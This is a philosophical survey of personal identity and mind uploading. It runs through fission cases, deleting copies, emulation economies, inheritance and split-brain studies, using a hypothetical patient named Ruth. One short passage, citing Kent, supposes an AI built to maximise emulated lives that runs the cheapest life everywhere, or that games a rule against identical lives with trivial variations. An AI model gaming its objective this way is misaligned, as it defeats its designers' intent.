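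Wiggins then supposes that surgeons divide Brown's brain and give each half a new body. Brown I and Brown II both seem to remember Brown's life, and nobody can dismiss their memories as they might Charles's, because everyone knows how they came by them. But from then on they are in different places, have different experiences and have to talk to each other like any two people.

Parfit puts himself in Brown's position and finds three possible outcomes: he does not survive, he survives as one of the two resulting people, or he survives as both. Against the first, he points out that people have survived the destruction of half of their brains. If he would have lived on with either half alone, he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The problem with the second is that the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one person rather than the other.

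This last answer could mean that there is still one person, who has two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit does not think this is absurd, but he thinks it stretches the idea of a person too far, since the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. The answer could also mean that the two people together make up a third, who is the original. Parfit imagines the two fighting a duel. Three people would be fighting, one on each side and one on both, and if a bullet killed one of them, it would be hard to say how many were left.

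Ruth's uploads differ from Brown's successors because neither upload contains any of her brain. This makes the surgical case especially awkward for critics of uploading who think that Ruth goes wherever enough of her living brain goes. They can deny that any upload is Ruth, but they still have to say what happens to her if surgeons divide her brain.

### A ban on branching

The simplest repair is to add a condition. Parfit suggests that X and Y are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and have no rival. A rival is someone else who is alive at the same time as one of them and psychologically continuous with the other. A and B are rivals, so neither is Ruth, and the first two steps of the derivation are false. If the clinic had started only A, A would have been Ruth.

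This condition is hard to accept for uploads because copies can be started at different times. Suppose the clinic starts A on Monday and B on Friday. Until Friday, A has no rival and seems to be Ruth. Perhaps when a technician on another floor starts B, Ruth ceases to exist and someone new replaces her, although nothing has changed inside A's computer. Or perhaps A was never Ruth, and whether A was Ruth on Monday depended on what the technician did on Friday. An enemy with access to the file could end Ruth's life by making another copy of her.

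Wiggins proposes a similar condition for brains. Everything that keeps a person's characteristic functions going must continue in one organised parcel, and no part may split off and function by itself. But he is uneasy about what this implies when surgeons destroy one half of Brown's brain and transplant the other. The transplanted half goes through just what it would have if both had survived. It seems wrong that people who met the survivor could not tell whether he was Brown until they found out what had happened to the other half. Wiggins therefore leans towards denying that even a lone surviving half is strictly Brown. He would describe it as we describe trees grown from cuttings, such as the apple trees all descended by grafting from the first Cox's Orange Pippin.

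Walker argues that a ban on branching amounts to the bodily view. If a machine destroys the original and makes three replicas, either none of them is the original person, which he calls the bodily view in disguise, or exactly one is, and only something like a lottery could decide which. But the two views differ about a single replica, which can be the original person under the ban but never under the bodily view.

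### The closest continuer

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a less strict rule. On his closest-continuer theory, Ruth is whichever later being is most closely related to her, as long as it is close enough and no other is equally close. He illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who fled the Nazis. If three members kept meeting in Istanbul and all the others had died, those three would be the Circle, but if nine others had kept meeting in America, the three would only be an offshoot.

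This theory gives answers many people find natural. After a nondestructive scan, Ruth is the woman who gets up from the table, and after a destructive one she is the upload. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, adopts the theory because it reconciles these conflicting intuitions, and concludes that Ruth could survive destructive uploading if a computer can have her kind of consciousness. But if the clinic starts A and B together after destroying her brain, they tie, and Ruth is dead, even though she would have survived as either one alone.

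Chalmers raises the usual complaint, that Ruth's survival should not depend on someone else's existence. Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, thinks the complaint is misplaced. Whether someone is an only child depends on whether other people exist, and in his view identity can depend on such outside facts too.

That shows that the theory is coherent. But a girl who gains a brother stops being an only child without anything terrible happening to her. If Ruth stops being A in the same way, merely because B exists, it is hard to see why she should dread it as she dreads death. So anyone who accepts the analogy should begin to wonder whether identity deserves the importance we give it.

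### Whether it matters which one is Ruth

Parfit concludes that it does not. Applied to Ruth, and granting for now that a single upload would give her what she wants from survival, his argument runs:

1. If the clinic starts only A, Ruth's relation to A contains everything that matters in survival.
2. Starting B as well does not change her relation to A.
3. So her relation to A still contains everything that matters when B exists.
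4. But when B exists, Ruth is not identical to A.
5. So identity is not what matters in survival.

On this view, psychological continuity matters instead, and Ruth has it twice over. Treating the loss of identity through division as death is "to confuse nought with two". Parfit compares someone who does this to someone who refuses a drug that would double his lifespan because he thinks taking it would kill him. After division, the extra years run side by side instead of one after another, but they are still years of life.

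Parfit, following Shoemaker, uses a broader notion called quasi-memory to answer the objection that A can remember Ruth's wedding only if A was the bride. A quasi-remembers the wedding if A seems to remember it, somebody did experience it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the way that ordinary memories do. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own life. Similarly, Ruth can form intentions for each upload to carry out, so that one finishes her book and the other learns to sail. She must be able to tell them apart in advance, perhaps by the view each will have from the window. Even then, she could not settle a conflict between duty and desire by assigning duty to A and pleasure to B, because A would wake up facing the same conflict.

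The argument gives Ruth good reason not to fear a second upload if she would have been content with one, but it doesn't answer her main question, which is whether she should be content with one. Its first premise is easy to grant when surgeons transplant half a brain, but much more contentious when nothing physical passes from Ruth to A. Parfit (1993) believes that psychological continuity matters whatever causes it, but acknowledges that his argument from division neither needs nor supports this belief. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still think it matters greatly that enough of the original brain continues to exist.

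Many philosophers resist even the conclusion about division. Diéguez (2022), in *Mind uploading and personal identity*, reports that Parfit has not persuaded many people, and that most writers on the subject think uploading would amount to death if what survived were not the same person in some strong sense. Ruth wants to know whether she will see the sea, the garden or nothing. Parfit thinks that once she knows how she will be related to A and B, there is nothing more to find out, but she may feel sure that there is. He concedes in his 1971 paper that he cannot disprove the belief that such questions always have an answer. Cases of division only make that belief less plausible, because each possible answer looks arbitrary.

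### Two people from the start

The philosopher David Lewis tried to reconcile Parfit's view of psychological continuity with the ordinary belief that identity matters. On his theory, a person extends through time and consists of brief stages linked by psychological continuity. Two people can share stages, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they part. A's life and B's life both include Ruth's seventy-four years. No single person becomes two, because there were two people all along, who shared one body until the scan. "Ruth" is a name for both of them.

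It sounds mad to say that two people lay down on the table. Lewis answers that we do not always count by strict identity. Someone crossing a stretch that two roads share will say she has one road to cross, and the clinic can likewise say it has one patient.

The number of people still depends on the future. If a historian runs Ruth's file a century from now, then there was also a third person from her birth onward. Parfit raised another objection, for cases where one of the two people dies soon after the division. Before the scan, Ruth says, "I hope I live a long time." Both people say this, but only one gets her wish, even though neither could have had a thought that was only about herself.

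Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, warns that even if Ruth's stages and A's make up a single object, this does not show that Ruth became A. Many theories of this type allow any stages to form a whole, even the early life of a trout and the late life of a turkey, but the trout did not turn into a turkey. Lewis can reply that only stages linked by psychological continuity make up a person, but Ruth still faces the question of whether a scan is the right kind of link.

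### Letting the person branch

Michael Cerullo, one of the researchers behind the biostasis survey, accepts that Ruth continues as both A and B. On his view, "psychological branching identity", her consciousness continues in any later being that has at least half of her psychological structure when it begins to run. He bases the threshold of one half on people who have lost half their brains and still seem to be the same person. Any number of uploads can qualify, so Ruth's survival never depends on whether somebody else exists.

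He supports the view with a thought experiment in which machines take over all of a brain's work and hand it back every 30 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to notice. If Ruth's consciousness could continue only in her original neurons, new subjects would keep coming into existence mid-thought while she went on talking normally. This is a fair challenge to theories that tie a person to particular neurons. It is a weaker objection to a ban on branching, because only one system is working at any given moment.

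The derivation at the start of this section poses the greater difficulty. If "continues as" means "is identical to", then A is B, which is false. If it means something weaker, Cerullo has not shown that either upload is Ruth. The threshold of one half makes the weaker reading hard to avoid. Suppose one upload has half of Ruth's psychology, and a second has half of the first one's. Each step passes the test, but the second upload has only a quarter of Ruth's psychology, so it fails when compared with her directly. If passing the test meant being identical, the second upload would have to be Ruth despite failing it.

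Cerullo regards numerical identity as the wrong notion because it excludes branching by definition, while Ruth wants to know whether her experience will go on, which is a reasonable question. But his view is close to that of Parfit, who also says that a person can continue as two people without being identical to either.

### Copies of a novel

Walker thinks both sides in this dispute are right, because "the same person" has two meanings. The philosopher Charles Peirce observed that a page may contain twenty instances of "the", although English has only one such word. Each instance is a token, and the word itself is a type. Likewise, every copy of *Hamlet* is a token of one play.

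Like Wiley and Koene, Walker compares people to works of literature. The bodily view is correct about tokens, so a destructive scan destroys the only token of Ruth, but the psychological view is correct about types, so Ruth the type lives on in A and B. A and B can both be Ruth without contradiction because they are two tokens of one type. The distinction also explains why people hesitate to step into a teletransporter that saves them three weeks on a spaceship, since they would give up their token for little benefit.

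Walker argues that the type can matter more than the token. In his example, aliens warn you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies can survive. Walker stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, and most of the people he has asked would choose the replica. His argument depends heavily on that stipulation, because people can also choose someone else's survival over their own. Parents who would die for a child know that they would not survive, and people who choose the replica may want their work and their marriage to be in good hands, whatever the instructions say.

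It is also unclear which type Ruth is. If the type includes every detail of her mind at the moment of the scan, A and B stop belonging to it as soon as they look out of different windows, and Ruth herself did not belong to it the day before the scan. If the type is loose enough to include a whole changing life, something has to determine which changes it allows. *Hamlet* doesn't raise this problem, since its text can stay the same.

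Goldwater goes further and argues that uploading can preserve a person only if people are abstract objects. He compares uploading to faxing, in which the original sheet of paper stays where it is and a second machine prints a new sheet from the information it receives. A brain transplant moves the brain itself, as posting a letter moves the paper, but a scan sends only information. The scan can therefore transmit Ruth only if she is that information.

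If Ruth is like a novel, which survives as long as any copy does, fission is harmless. The two people who result, A and B, could both embody her without being identical to each other. Goldwater points out, though, that the leading theories of personal identity all treat a person as a particular thing, more like a painting, which is lost if the canvas burns even when a good reproduction survives. He also denies that gradual replacement is a form of uploading, since it repairs a brain where it is and transmits nothing elsewhere.

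Goldwater defends the idea that people are abstract against quick dismissal, though he does not claim that it is true. Parfit objected that it would be inappropriate to love an abstract object, and Goldwater answers that people love symphonies. The philosopher Eric Olson objected that abstract objects do not do anything. Goldwater replies that an author can revise a novel, and that an abstract person could act through a body much as a soul is supposed to. These answers do not help much with pain. If A has a headache, something in the computer hurts, and it is hard to believe that the sufferer is a pattern that exists equally in B, who feels fine.

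An optimist can also reject Goldwater's starting assumption that something has to travel to the computer for Ruth to end up there. On a psychological theory like Lewis's, nothing has to travel. A later stage belongs to Ruth's life because her earlier stages caused it in the right way, and stages of one life could be in different places. Goldwater has shown that a scan does not send a particular thing to the computer, but not that a person has to be sent anywhere to survive.

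### Two uploads and a dying original

Now suppose the clinic can scan Ruth without harming her. At noon it starts A and B, and the woman with the original body gets up. At one o'clock she dies of the illness that brought her there. The theories differ on what has happened, though all are consistent with the same medical records. The table assumes that the uploads are conscious and that a scan is an acceptable causal link, except where a theory implies otherwise.

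| Theory | What it gives up | From noon to one o'clock | After one o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily view (Williams) | Inheriting a psychology is enough | The woman is Ruth | Ruth is dead |
| Strict ban on branching | Inheriting a psychology is enough even if there are rivals | Nobody is Ruth | Ruth has been gone since noon |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Inheriting a psychology is enough even if someone else is closer | The woman is Ruth | Ruth is dead, and A and B tie |
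| Parfit on what matters | Identity is what matters | Ruth has what matters in all three | She has it in A and B |
| Multiple occupancy (Lewis) | Only one person lay down on the table | Three people, who shared a life until noon, are alive | One has died and two live on |
| Branching identity (Cerullo) | Continuing as someone is a one-to-one relation | Ruth continues in all three | She continues in A and B |
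| Type and token (Walker) | "The same person" has one meaning | The woman is the original token, and all three share Ruth's type | The original token is gone, and the type survives |
| People as abstract objects (Goldwater's condition for uploading) | A person is a particular thing | All three embody Ruth | A and B embody her |
| Further-fact view | Inheriting a psychology is enough | At most one is Ruth, and nobody can tell which | Ruth may be alive or dead |

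The strict ban leads to the least believable conclusion, that Ruth vanished at noon because a computer started up nearby. Yet the woman has the same body and brain as before, and nothing has interrupted her thoughts. A psychological theorist can avoid this conclusion by giving extra weight to the original brain, which leads to something like Nozick's theory.

Nozick worried about cases in which the original briefly outlives the scan. If the woman had died during the scan and the clinic had started only A, Ruth would have lived on as A. Because the woman survived for another hour, she was the closest continuer during that hour, and it seems that Ruth died with her. Nozick found it hard to believe that such a short overlap could determine whether Ruth survives. He could apply the theory to whole lives, so that a long-lived upload counts as a closer continuer than a woman with an hour left.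 But this would imply that the woman on the ward at half past twelve is not Ruth, even though she has Ruth's own body and brain.

The hour is also a problem for Parfit. A and B remember everything up to noon but nothing the woman thought afterwards. In *Reasons and Persons* he compares a case like this to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of one's last waking minutes. People who take such pills do not think they are about to die, even though nobody will remember what they are thinking. The comparison is reassuring for Ruth at eleven in the morning, because she loses no more than an hour if she would be content to continue as an upload. It is much less reassuring at half past twelve. Someone who has taken a pill expects to wake up in the same bed with the same brain, but the woman's brain is about to stop for good, and the people who will carry on her life are already looking at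 the sea and the garden.

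## What happens to the copies after they part

By half past twelve, A and B have been running for thirty minutes and are no longer exactly alike. One has been watching waves and the other a flower bed.

An emulation's next state depends only on its present state and its inputs, so if A and B started in the same state, followed the same rule and received the same inputs, they would stay identical forever. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines such copies sealed inside separate computers, each with a replica of the same simulated world. Even chance events don't make them diverge, because every computer draws its random numbers from the same prepared list.

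In practice, the two uploads' surroundings will differ, if only in the view. If the clinic also gives each upload its own random noise, to mimic the noise in a living brain, they will diverge even in identical rooms. Chaos then enlarges the difference. If it doubled every second, a difference of one part in a billion would reach full size in about thirty seconds, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. The growth would then level off, because both uploads are still limited to what Ruth's brain could do. Their neurons might be firing in quite different patterns while both wanted a cup of tea. Their opinions and characters would take much longer to diverge.

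After a nondestructive scan, the upload and the person scanned are never exactly alike. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser argues on the blog 13.7 Cosmos & Culture (2015) that every measurement contains errors, so nobody can make a perfect copy of a person. He is probably right, but an upload can still meet the looser standard of having errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

Philosophical views differ on when A and B become different people. For Wiley, a person is a pattern that two machines can run at once, so there is one person until A and B sense or remember different things. That could happen almost immediately, or much later if the clinic keeps both in stasis. Cerullo also thinks that copies become different selves once their experiences diverge, but he leaves open whether two uploads made a minute apart share an identity. Someone who counts running minds rather than patterns will say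 that there were two people from the start. Others judge by how alike A and B are. Cold Takes' *what counts as death* defends a view on which the self is constantly replaced, partly because the writer's self of ten years ago feels like a different person. By that standard, A and B might take a decade to become different people. No brain measurement could decide between these views, because people who agreed on every difference between A and B could still disagree about which differences matter.

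### Should Ruth expect to wake as the upload?

Suppose Ruth still has some months to live, and the clinic scans her without harming her. Afterwards there will be an upload and a woman with the old body. Ruth wants to know whether she has a one-half chance of waking as the upload.

The case for one half starts after the scan, when the woman and the upload both wake with their eyes closed, in beds that feel the same. Each knows that one of them is the upload but has no evidence about which. The clinic could even plant false clues, as Wiley suggests, by putting a virtual-reality headset on the woman and showing the upload a replica of the scanning room. Each should therefore give equal odds to being the upload and being the woman. Ruth knows in advance that both will reason this way, so perhaps she should already assign a probability of one half to waking as the upload.

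Repeating the procedure seems to support this. If one person is scanned and copied, and everyone who results is scanned and copied again, for ten rounds in all, there will be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 people. Each will remember ten awakenings, each as either the new upload or the one who stayed behind. About two-thirds of them (672) will have woken as the upload four, five or six times, so to most of them the past will look like a series of coin tosses.

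But before a coin toss, the gambler doesn't know how the coin will land. Ruth knows that the woman and the upload will both wake up, and what each of them will see. The woman with her eyes closed doesn't know where she is, but Ruth, before the scan, does. The 1,024 histories only show what fraction of people will remember what, which Ruth could have worked out in advance.

If we calculate Ruth's odds by counting her successors, ordering 999 uploads would apparently reduce her chance of waking in her dying body to one in a thousand, even though the woman on the table would wake up just as ill as before. If the hardware is duplicated, it may also be unclear how many uploads there are to count.

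Wiley thinks Ruth shouldn't project herself forward, because memory only links a person to the past. She should instead imagine each later person looking back, and both will remember being her. This removes the puzzle but raises a serious problem, because Ruth also expects to wake up in her own bed tomorrow. If looking forward is a mistake when she thinks about the scan, Wiley needs to explain why it isn't a mistake when she thinks about tomorrow.

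Theories of fission disagree about the chance that a person who is scanned will wake up as the copy. On the bodily view the chance is zero, while on a further-fact view there is a hidden fact about which one the person will be, and a probability can apply to it. If there is no such fact, one half seems to be the right answer for someone who has woken up and not yet checked which one they are, but there is no good reason to use that figure before the scan.

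Ruth may still need to decide how to divide her savings between nursing for the woman and a better computer for the upload. If she cares equally about both, she will give their interests equal weight, much as she would if she had an even chance of becoming either one. But if the scan leaves the old body in agony, somebody will certainly suffer it, whereas a gambler can accept a risk of agony because it may never happen.

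All this assumes that someone could copy a brain well enough for there to be two serious candidates. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson questions that assumption and asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a brain without destroying it. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can duplicate an unknown quantum state, but nobody knows whether thought depends on such states in the brain. Aaronson explores the idea that outsiders could not even assign reliable probabilities to what people will do. He is sceptical of this idea, and says it would be false if outsiders could predict people as well as they can predict a digital computer with a random-number generator.

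An upload would normally be such a computer. If the picture is right, Ruth has a kind of unpredictability that her upload lacks, and she has less reason to regard the two as equal candidates. If it is wrong, a clinic could predict what an upload will do by saving its state and running a second copy ahead of it. But the second copy would also believe its choice was the real one, and an upload that knew about the practice could not rule out being the copy run for the forecast. Aaronson also asks whether trillions of replicas would each have their own awareness or share a single one. If they shared one, Ruth would have no separate experiences to choose between when working out what to expect.

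### Deleting a copy after a minute, a day or a year

Suppose the clinic scans Ruth without harming her, starts a conscious upload called B, and later deletes B painlessly. Ruth is alive throughout, and the clinic keeps the original scan.

McKenzie and colleagues describe a disagreement among people who think that uploading preserves the person. Some hold that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death. McKenzie and colleagues cite Cerullo and Wiley for this view. Others hold that identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible in some circumstances if the memories persist. For this they cite Hayworth, whose essay identifies the self with its store of memories, skills and habits but does not discuss deletion.

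On the memory view, the loss depends heavily on when the clinic deletes B. Ruth has lived for about 39 million minutes. If the clinic deletes B after one minute, nearly everything B knew survives in Ruth and in the scan. After a day, the loss is one part in 27,000 of a lifetime's memories, and after a year it is about one part in 75.

Even the last figure seems far too small. In a year B could have learned to sail, made friends and fallen in love. Deleting B would be worse than making Ruth forget a year of her life, because Ruth would lose only memories and would still exist afterwards. B's friends would hardly be consoled if the clinic offered to add a perfect record of B's year to Ruth's memories.

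The death view has more trouble with deletion after a minute. If B becomes a new person as soon as it sees something new, then a technician who notices a glitch after one second and restarts the program has killed someone. Defenders can accept this without treating all deaths as equally bad. After a minute, Ruth still shares nearly all of B's plans and can carry them out herself, whereas after a year there are people and projects that only B can return to. But B loses about as much future in either case, so anyone who thinks death is bad because of the future it takes away will find the early deletion nearly as bad as the late one.

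Ruth's survival doesn't seem to give B a way to survive. Her later life continues from the Ruth who lay down on the table, and nothing B thinks or does contributes to it. However much the two have in common, B will not wake up as Ruth. Scientific American's *Why the “You” in an Afterlife Wouldn't Really Be You* compares a copy to a twin and points out that nobody looks at a twin and thinks, "There I am."

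In a video that Gleiser discusses, Hayworth asks whether someone held at gunpoint should be comfortable with dying if an identical copy lived on. He thinks evolution has programmed people to push the gun away, and he questions whether this makes sense once a copy exists. His explanation may be correct, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, because evolution also explains reasonable fears, such as the fear of falling off cliffs.

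Deleting B harms Ruth much less than it harms B. Ruth may lose a companion, or a successor she was counting on, though the clinic can start another from the scan. She can consent to her own loss, but it is less clear that she can consent to B's. B remembers signing the consent form, perhaps calmly, but when Ruth signed it she knew that one of her successors would go home.

### Workers who last an afternoon

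Temporary copies are central to the economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book about a future economy run by brain emulations. Most of his emulations are "spurs", short-lived copies made for a single task. Because copying is cheap, competition drives wages down almost to subsistence. A typical emulation runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain.

At a thousand times human speed, one minute on the clinic's clock is almost seventeen hours for B, one day is about two years and nine months, and one year is a thousand years. A law that let clinics delete any copy within a day would therefore let them end someone who had lived a separate life for up to two years and nine months. If the length of a separate life matters, the law has to measure it by the copy's own clock.

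Spurs might not mind being ended. A worker could decide to make a copy that will do the accounts and then stop, and the copy would remember thinking this was sensible. But the economist Bryan Caplan has argued that the emulations in such an economy would be copies of the most docile, robot-like people, which Hanson disputes. If Caplan is right, a spur's calm is weak evidence about whether ending it does harm, because employers would have picked it for being calm.

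Saving the spur's final state would take some storage, but it would be safer than erasing it, since someone could restart the spur later. If nobody ever does, the spur is no better off than if it had been deleted. *Can software suffer?* (2014) summarises a paper in which Anders Sandberg asks when it would be appropriate to kill or revive an emulation, and what follows if someone kills one version and leaves others running. According to the summary, many of these questions are unresolved or, for now, unresolvable.

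### Is a second life worth as much as the first?

Kent's thought experiment is about which lives to start. Alice, Bob and others are 21 and dying of a disease that has spared their brains, and a clinic has just enough time to scan them. It can then run N lives, either N different people once each or Alice N times, with exactly the same life every time. It can run them side by side or one after another. Every emulation has a rich simulated world to live in. Nobody outside will ever observe the lives or be affected by them, so the only reason to run them is that they are good in themselves. Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious and are still the people who were scanned.

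Kent finds no good reason to care whether the lives run together or in sequence. The choice between running Alice N times and running N different people is harder. If each life has value V, both options are worth NV, and repeating Alice takes fewer resources because it needs only one scan. Yet Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that it would be worse to create a universe with a billion identical Alices than one with a billion different people. He calls the view that repeats add nothing "replication futility", and the weaker view that N repeats are worth less than N different lives "replication inferiority".

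The usual explanation for diminishing value doesn't apply here. An eleventh orange is less welcome than the first because the eater has already had ten, but no Alice has experienced any of the other lives. Fairness may explain part of the intuition, since giving Alice every life leaves Bob with none. Kent also imagines being promised an extra year of life and then learning that the same year would run several times, which would add little to his gratitude. He suspects Parfit was inclined to agree, because Parfit called division about as good as ordinary survival even though it doubles the years to be lived.

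Kent then supposes that the copies differ slightly, with a dot in Alice's visual field briefly the wrong shade once or twice in a lifetime. A glitch that small could hardly make a worthless repeat valuable, so if identical repeats add nothing, nearly identical ones must add almost nothing. Kent is asking how much good a universe contains. By that measure, deleting B after a minute seems to matter little, but B could reasonably reply that deletion could still harm it.

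Replication futility, the view that exact repeats of an experience add nothing, is harder to defend when the experience is suffering. It implies that running the same hour of torture a thousand times is no worse than running it once, which few people would accept. Those who reject that conclusion but still think happy repeats are worthless have to explain why repetition matters for pain but not for pleasure.

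Kent sees practical dangers both in counting identical lives separately and in discounting similar ones. An artificial intelligence designed to maximise the number of emulated lives might find the life that needs the fewest resources and run it everywhere. If its designers told it to ignore identical lives, it would probably produce trivial variations. To prevent this, they would have to define how similar two lives can be before the second counts for less, and someone could then use the definition to argue that certain living people matter less because they are all alike. Kent therefore suggests treating any two existing human lives as infinitely different.

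### One house and one marriage

For three years, Arnaud du Tilh lived under Martin Guerre's name with Guerre's wife and children, until the real Guerre came home from the war. The court could decide between the two men because one of them was lying, and du Tilh was hanged in front of Guerre's house in September 1560.

Ruth and her upload could both sincerely claim her house, since both would remember choosing the wallpaper. In a forum post, *your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat*, the writer expects that a copy would feel entitled to everything he owns and might be jealous of the time he spends with his wife. He says he would feel just as entitled if he were the copy.

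Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Mind Uploading & the Construction of Identity*, argue that personal identity is socially constructed, and compare uploading with the reincarnation of the Dalai Lama. If they are right, Ruth's family and the courts play a large part in making one claimant Ruth. That might settle who keeps her passport, but the rejected claimant, who has the same memories and attachment to her family, could still have lost something.

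Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, studied what people look for in a successor. They asked 704 Americans, recruited online, to imagine that a hyperspace accident was about to replace them with two people, A and B. The accident would divide five things between A and B: the participant's body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Whatever A or B did not inherit would come from a random stranger of the same age and sex. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible divisions, then split $100,000 of imaginary compensation between A and B.

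Participants most often split the money evenly. On average, though, they gave more to a successor who had their memory or their personality. Body, friends and possessions had no significant effect. When one successor had the memory and the other had the personality, more than half of participants divided the money roughly equally.

An even split could mean that someone identified with both successors or with neither, or just wanted to be fair. Another 87 participants said they were trying to make up for what one of the two had lost, which was not what the researchers had asked for. In a second study, 821 people therefore had to choose a single heir to an indivisible inheritance. Having the participant's memory multiplied a successor's odds of being chosen by about 9.5, personality by 3.7, the body by about 1.6 and friends by about 1.5. Possessions still had no significant effect. These figures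 imply that a successor with only the participant's memory would be chosen almost half the time against one with the personality, body, friends and possessions.

Some participants in both studies agreed that they would be both successors at once, which most philosophers regard as a contradiction. The studies are less informative about Ruth's house. After a good nondestructive scan, the woman and the upload both have her memory and personality, and Woike and colleagues never offered participants a choice between two such successors. Their participants were also deciding how to treat their own successors, and a judge might decide differently.

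Ruth could reduce the conflict by making a will before the scan, while there is only one person to sign it. But the will cannot make the upload stop missing her husband, and Ruth has no right to decide whom he lives with. He might want to live with the woman he married, or with both, or he might find the situation unbearable. The woman who keeps the marriage can also be harmed by a rival who knows every secret she ever told him.

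Promises are easier to divide between the successors. If Ruth owes a neighbour $1,000, the neighbour should get the money once, and the successors can work out who pays. If she promised to keep the neighbour's secret, each successor has to keep it, because either one could reveal it.

Guilt is harder to divide. Suppose Ruth stole from her employer the year before the scan. If only someone identical to the thief can deserve punishment, and neither successor is identical to her, she could escape punishment by having herself copied. If both successors serve the full sentence, one theft is punished twice. The employer is owed the money only once, but both successors remember planning the theft, and a sentence meant to change the thief's character would have to apply to both. A theft that the upload commits the following spring is different. The woman didn't commit it, though the police might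 reasonably investigate her, since she and the upload had the same character and the same reasons to steal a few months earlier.

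## Can one consciousness divide or fade during the transfer?

The two uploads who looked out at the sea and the garden ran on separate computers, so each clearly had its own experiences. Gradual uploading is harder to judge. Halfway through, part of Ruth's brain is tissue and part is a program, and both parts control the same body and voice. They might support one stream of experience or two, or her experience might be fading while she chats to the nurse.

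*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about the topic, defines the unity of consciousness by the number of first-person perspectives. Consciousness is unified if everything a brain experiences belongs to one subject, however disorganised the experiences are, and divided if there are two perspectives.

Divided consciousness differs from copying, which produces a second complete mind elsewhere. It also differs from dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct identities usually take turns controlling a person's behaviour, often with memory gaps between them, and which involves no surgical division of the brain. Ordinary inner conflict is even less like divided consciousness, because a single subject must feel the conflicting desires at once, as when a smoker wants both to quit and to have a cigarette.

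Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of unity. Experiences have access unity if a person can use them together, for instance by comparing them or mentioning both in one sentence. They have phenomenal unity if the person feels them together. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes a view, defended by Tim Bayne and others, that some neurological patients lack access unity but keep phenomenal unity. If that is possible, testing what Ruth can compare or report won't settle how many subjects there are.

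### Patients with a severed corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing these "split-brain" patients at Caltech. Their method relied on the fact that the right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of centre and mainly controls the left hand, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere.

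When the researchers flashed a picture on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing, yet picked out the matching object with the left hand. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on that side, but couldn't explain why. De Haan and colleagues describe another experiment in which the researchers flashed a digit on the left and Joe guessed numbers aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right one. This looks like two agents communicating, though Joe may have been a single agent who knew the digit and had trouble saying it.

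Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, describes similar results from earlier experiments on monkeys. The monkeys looked through polarising filters, so that each hemisphere saw a different pattern in the same place. From the same series of movements and rewards, one hemisphere learned to choose circles and avoid crosses while the other learned the reverse. In human patients, he reports, the left hemisphere had no direct awareness of what the right one was doing, although emotions passed quickly between them. He concludes that the operation produces "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium".

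Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally in company and say they feel the same as before the operation, which makes it hard to believe that their consciousness has divided. Many experiments also show some exchange between the hemispheres. De Haan and colleagues report that the patients can tell whether two sloping lines on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended, and can perceive motion between a dot on the left and a dot on the right. Most of them still can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides match.

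Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account more directly in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Neither could compare stimuli across the two sides, so perception did seem divided. But both could report when something appeared anywhere in view, and could recognise what and where it was far more often than by guessing. They did equally well answering aloud, with the left hand or with the right, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues infer that the cut divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. In Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*, Pinto estimates that the separated hemispheres exchange perhaps one bit per second.

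That inference goes beyond the data, because two perceivers could learn to coordinate their answers. One hemisphere might pick up what the other has seen from a slight movement of the eyes or face, a process called cross-cueing. Information could also travel through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. More than one of these explanations could be true, and none establishes how many subjects there are.

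In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four new patients. Surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum in three, NR, TJ and LJ. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had to stop early because of trouble with a nearby artery, leaving about a centimetre intact at the back. The scores are from tasks in which one hemisphere received the information and the other had to answer.

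| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's results are the most striking. She located all 26 touches when she answered with the hand that was touched, but only 4 of 30 when she answered with the other. When the testers put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. The other results are less clear. NR named three of five objects correctly, but Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it fell just short of statistical significance, assuming that a guess would be right a fifth of the time. Unless he knew which five objects to expect, three correct names are hard to explain as guesses.

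Still, the three patients as a group resemble Sperry's patients more than Pinto's. Bekir and colleagues think cross-cueing may explain the apparent unity in Pinto's patients.

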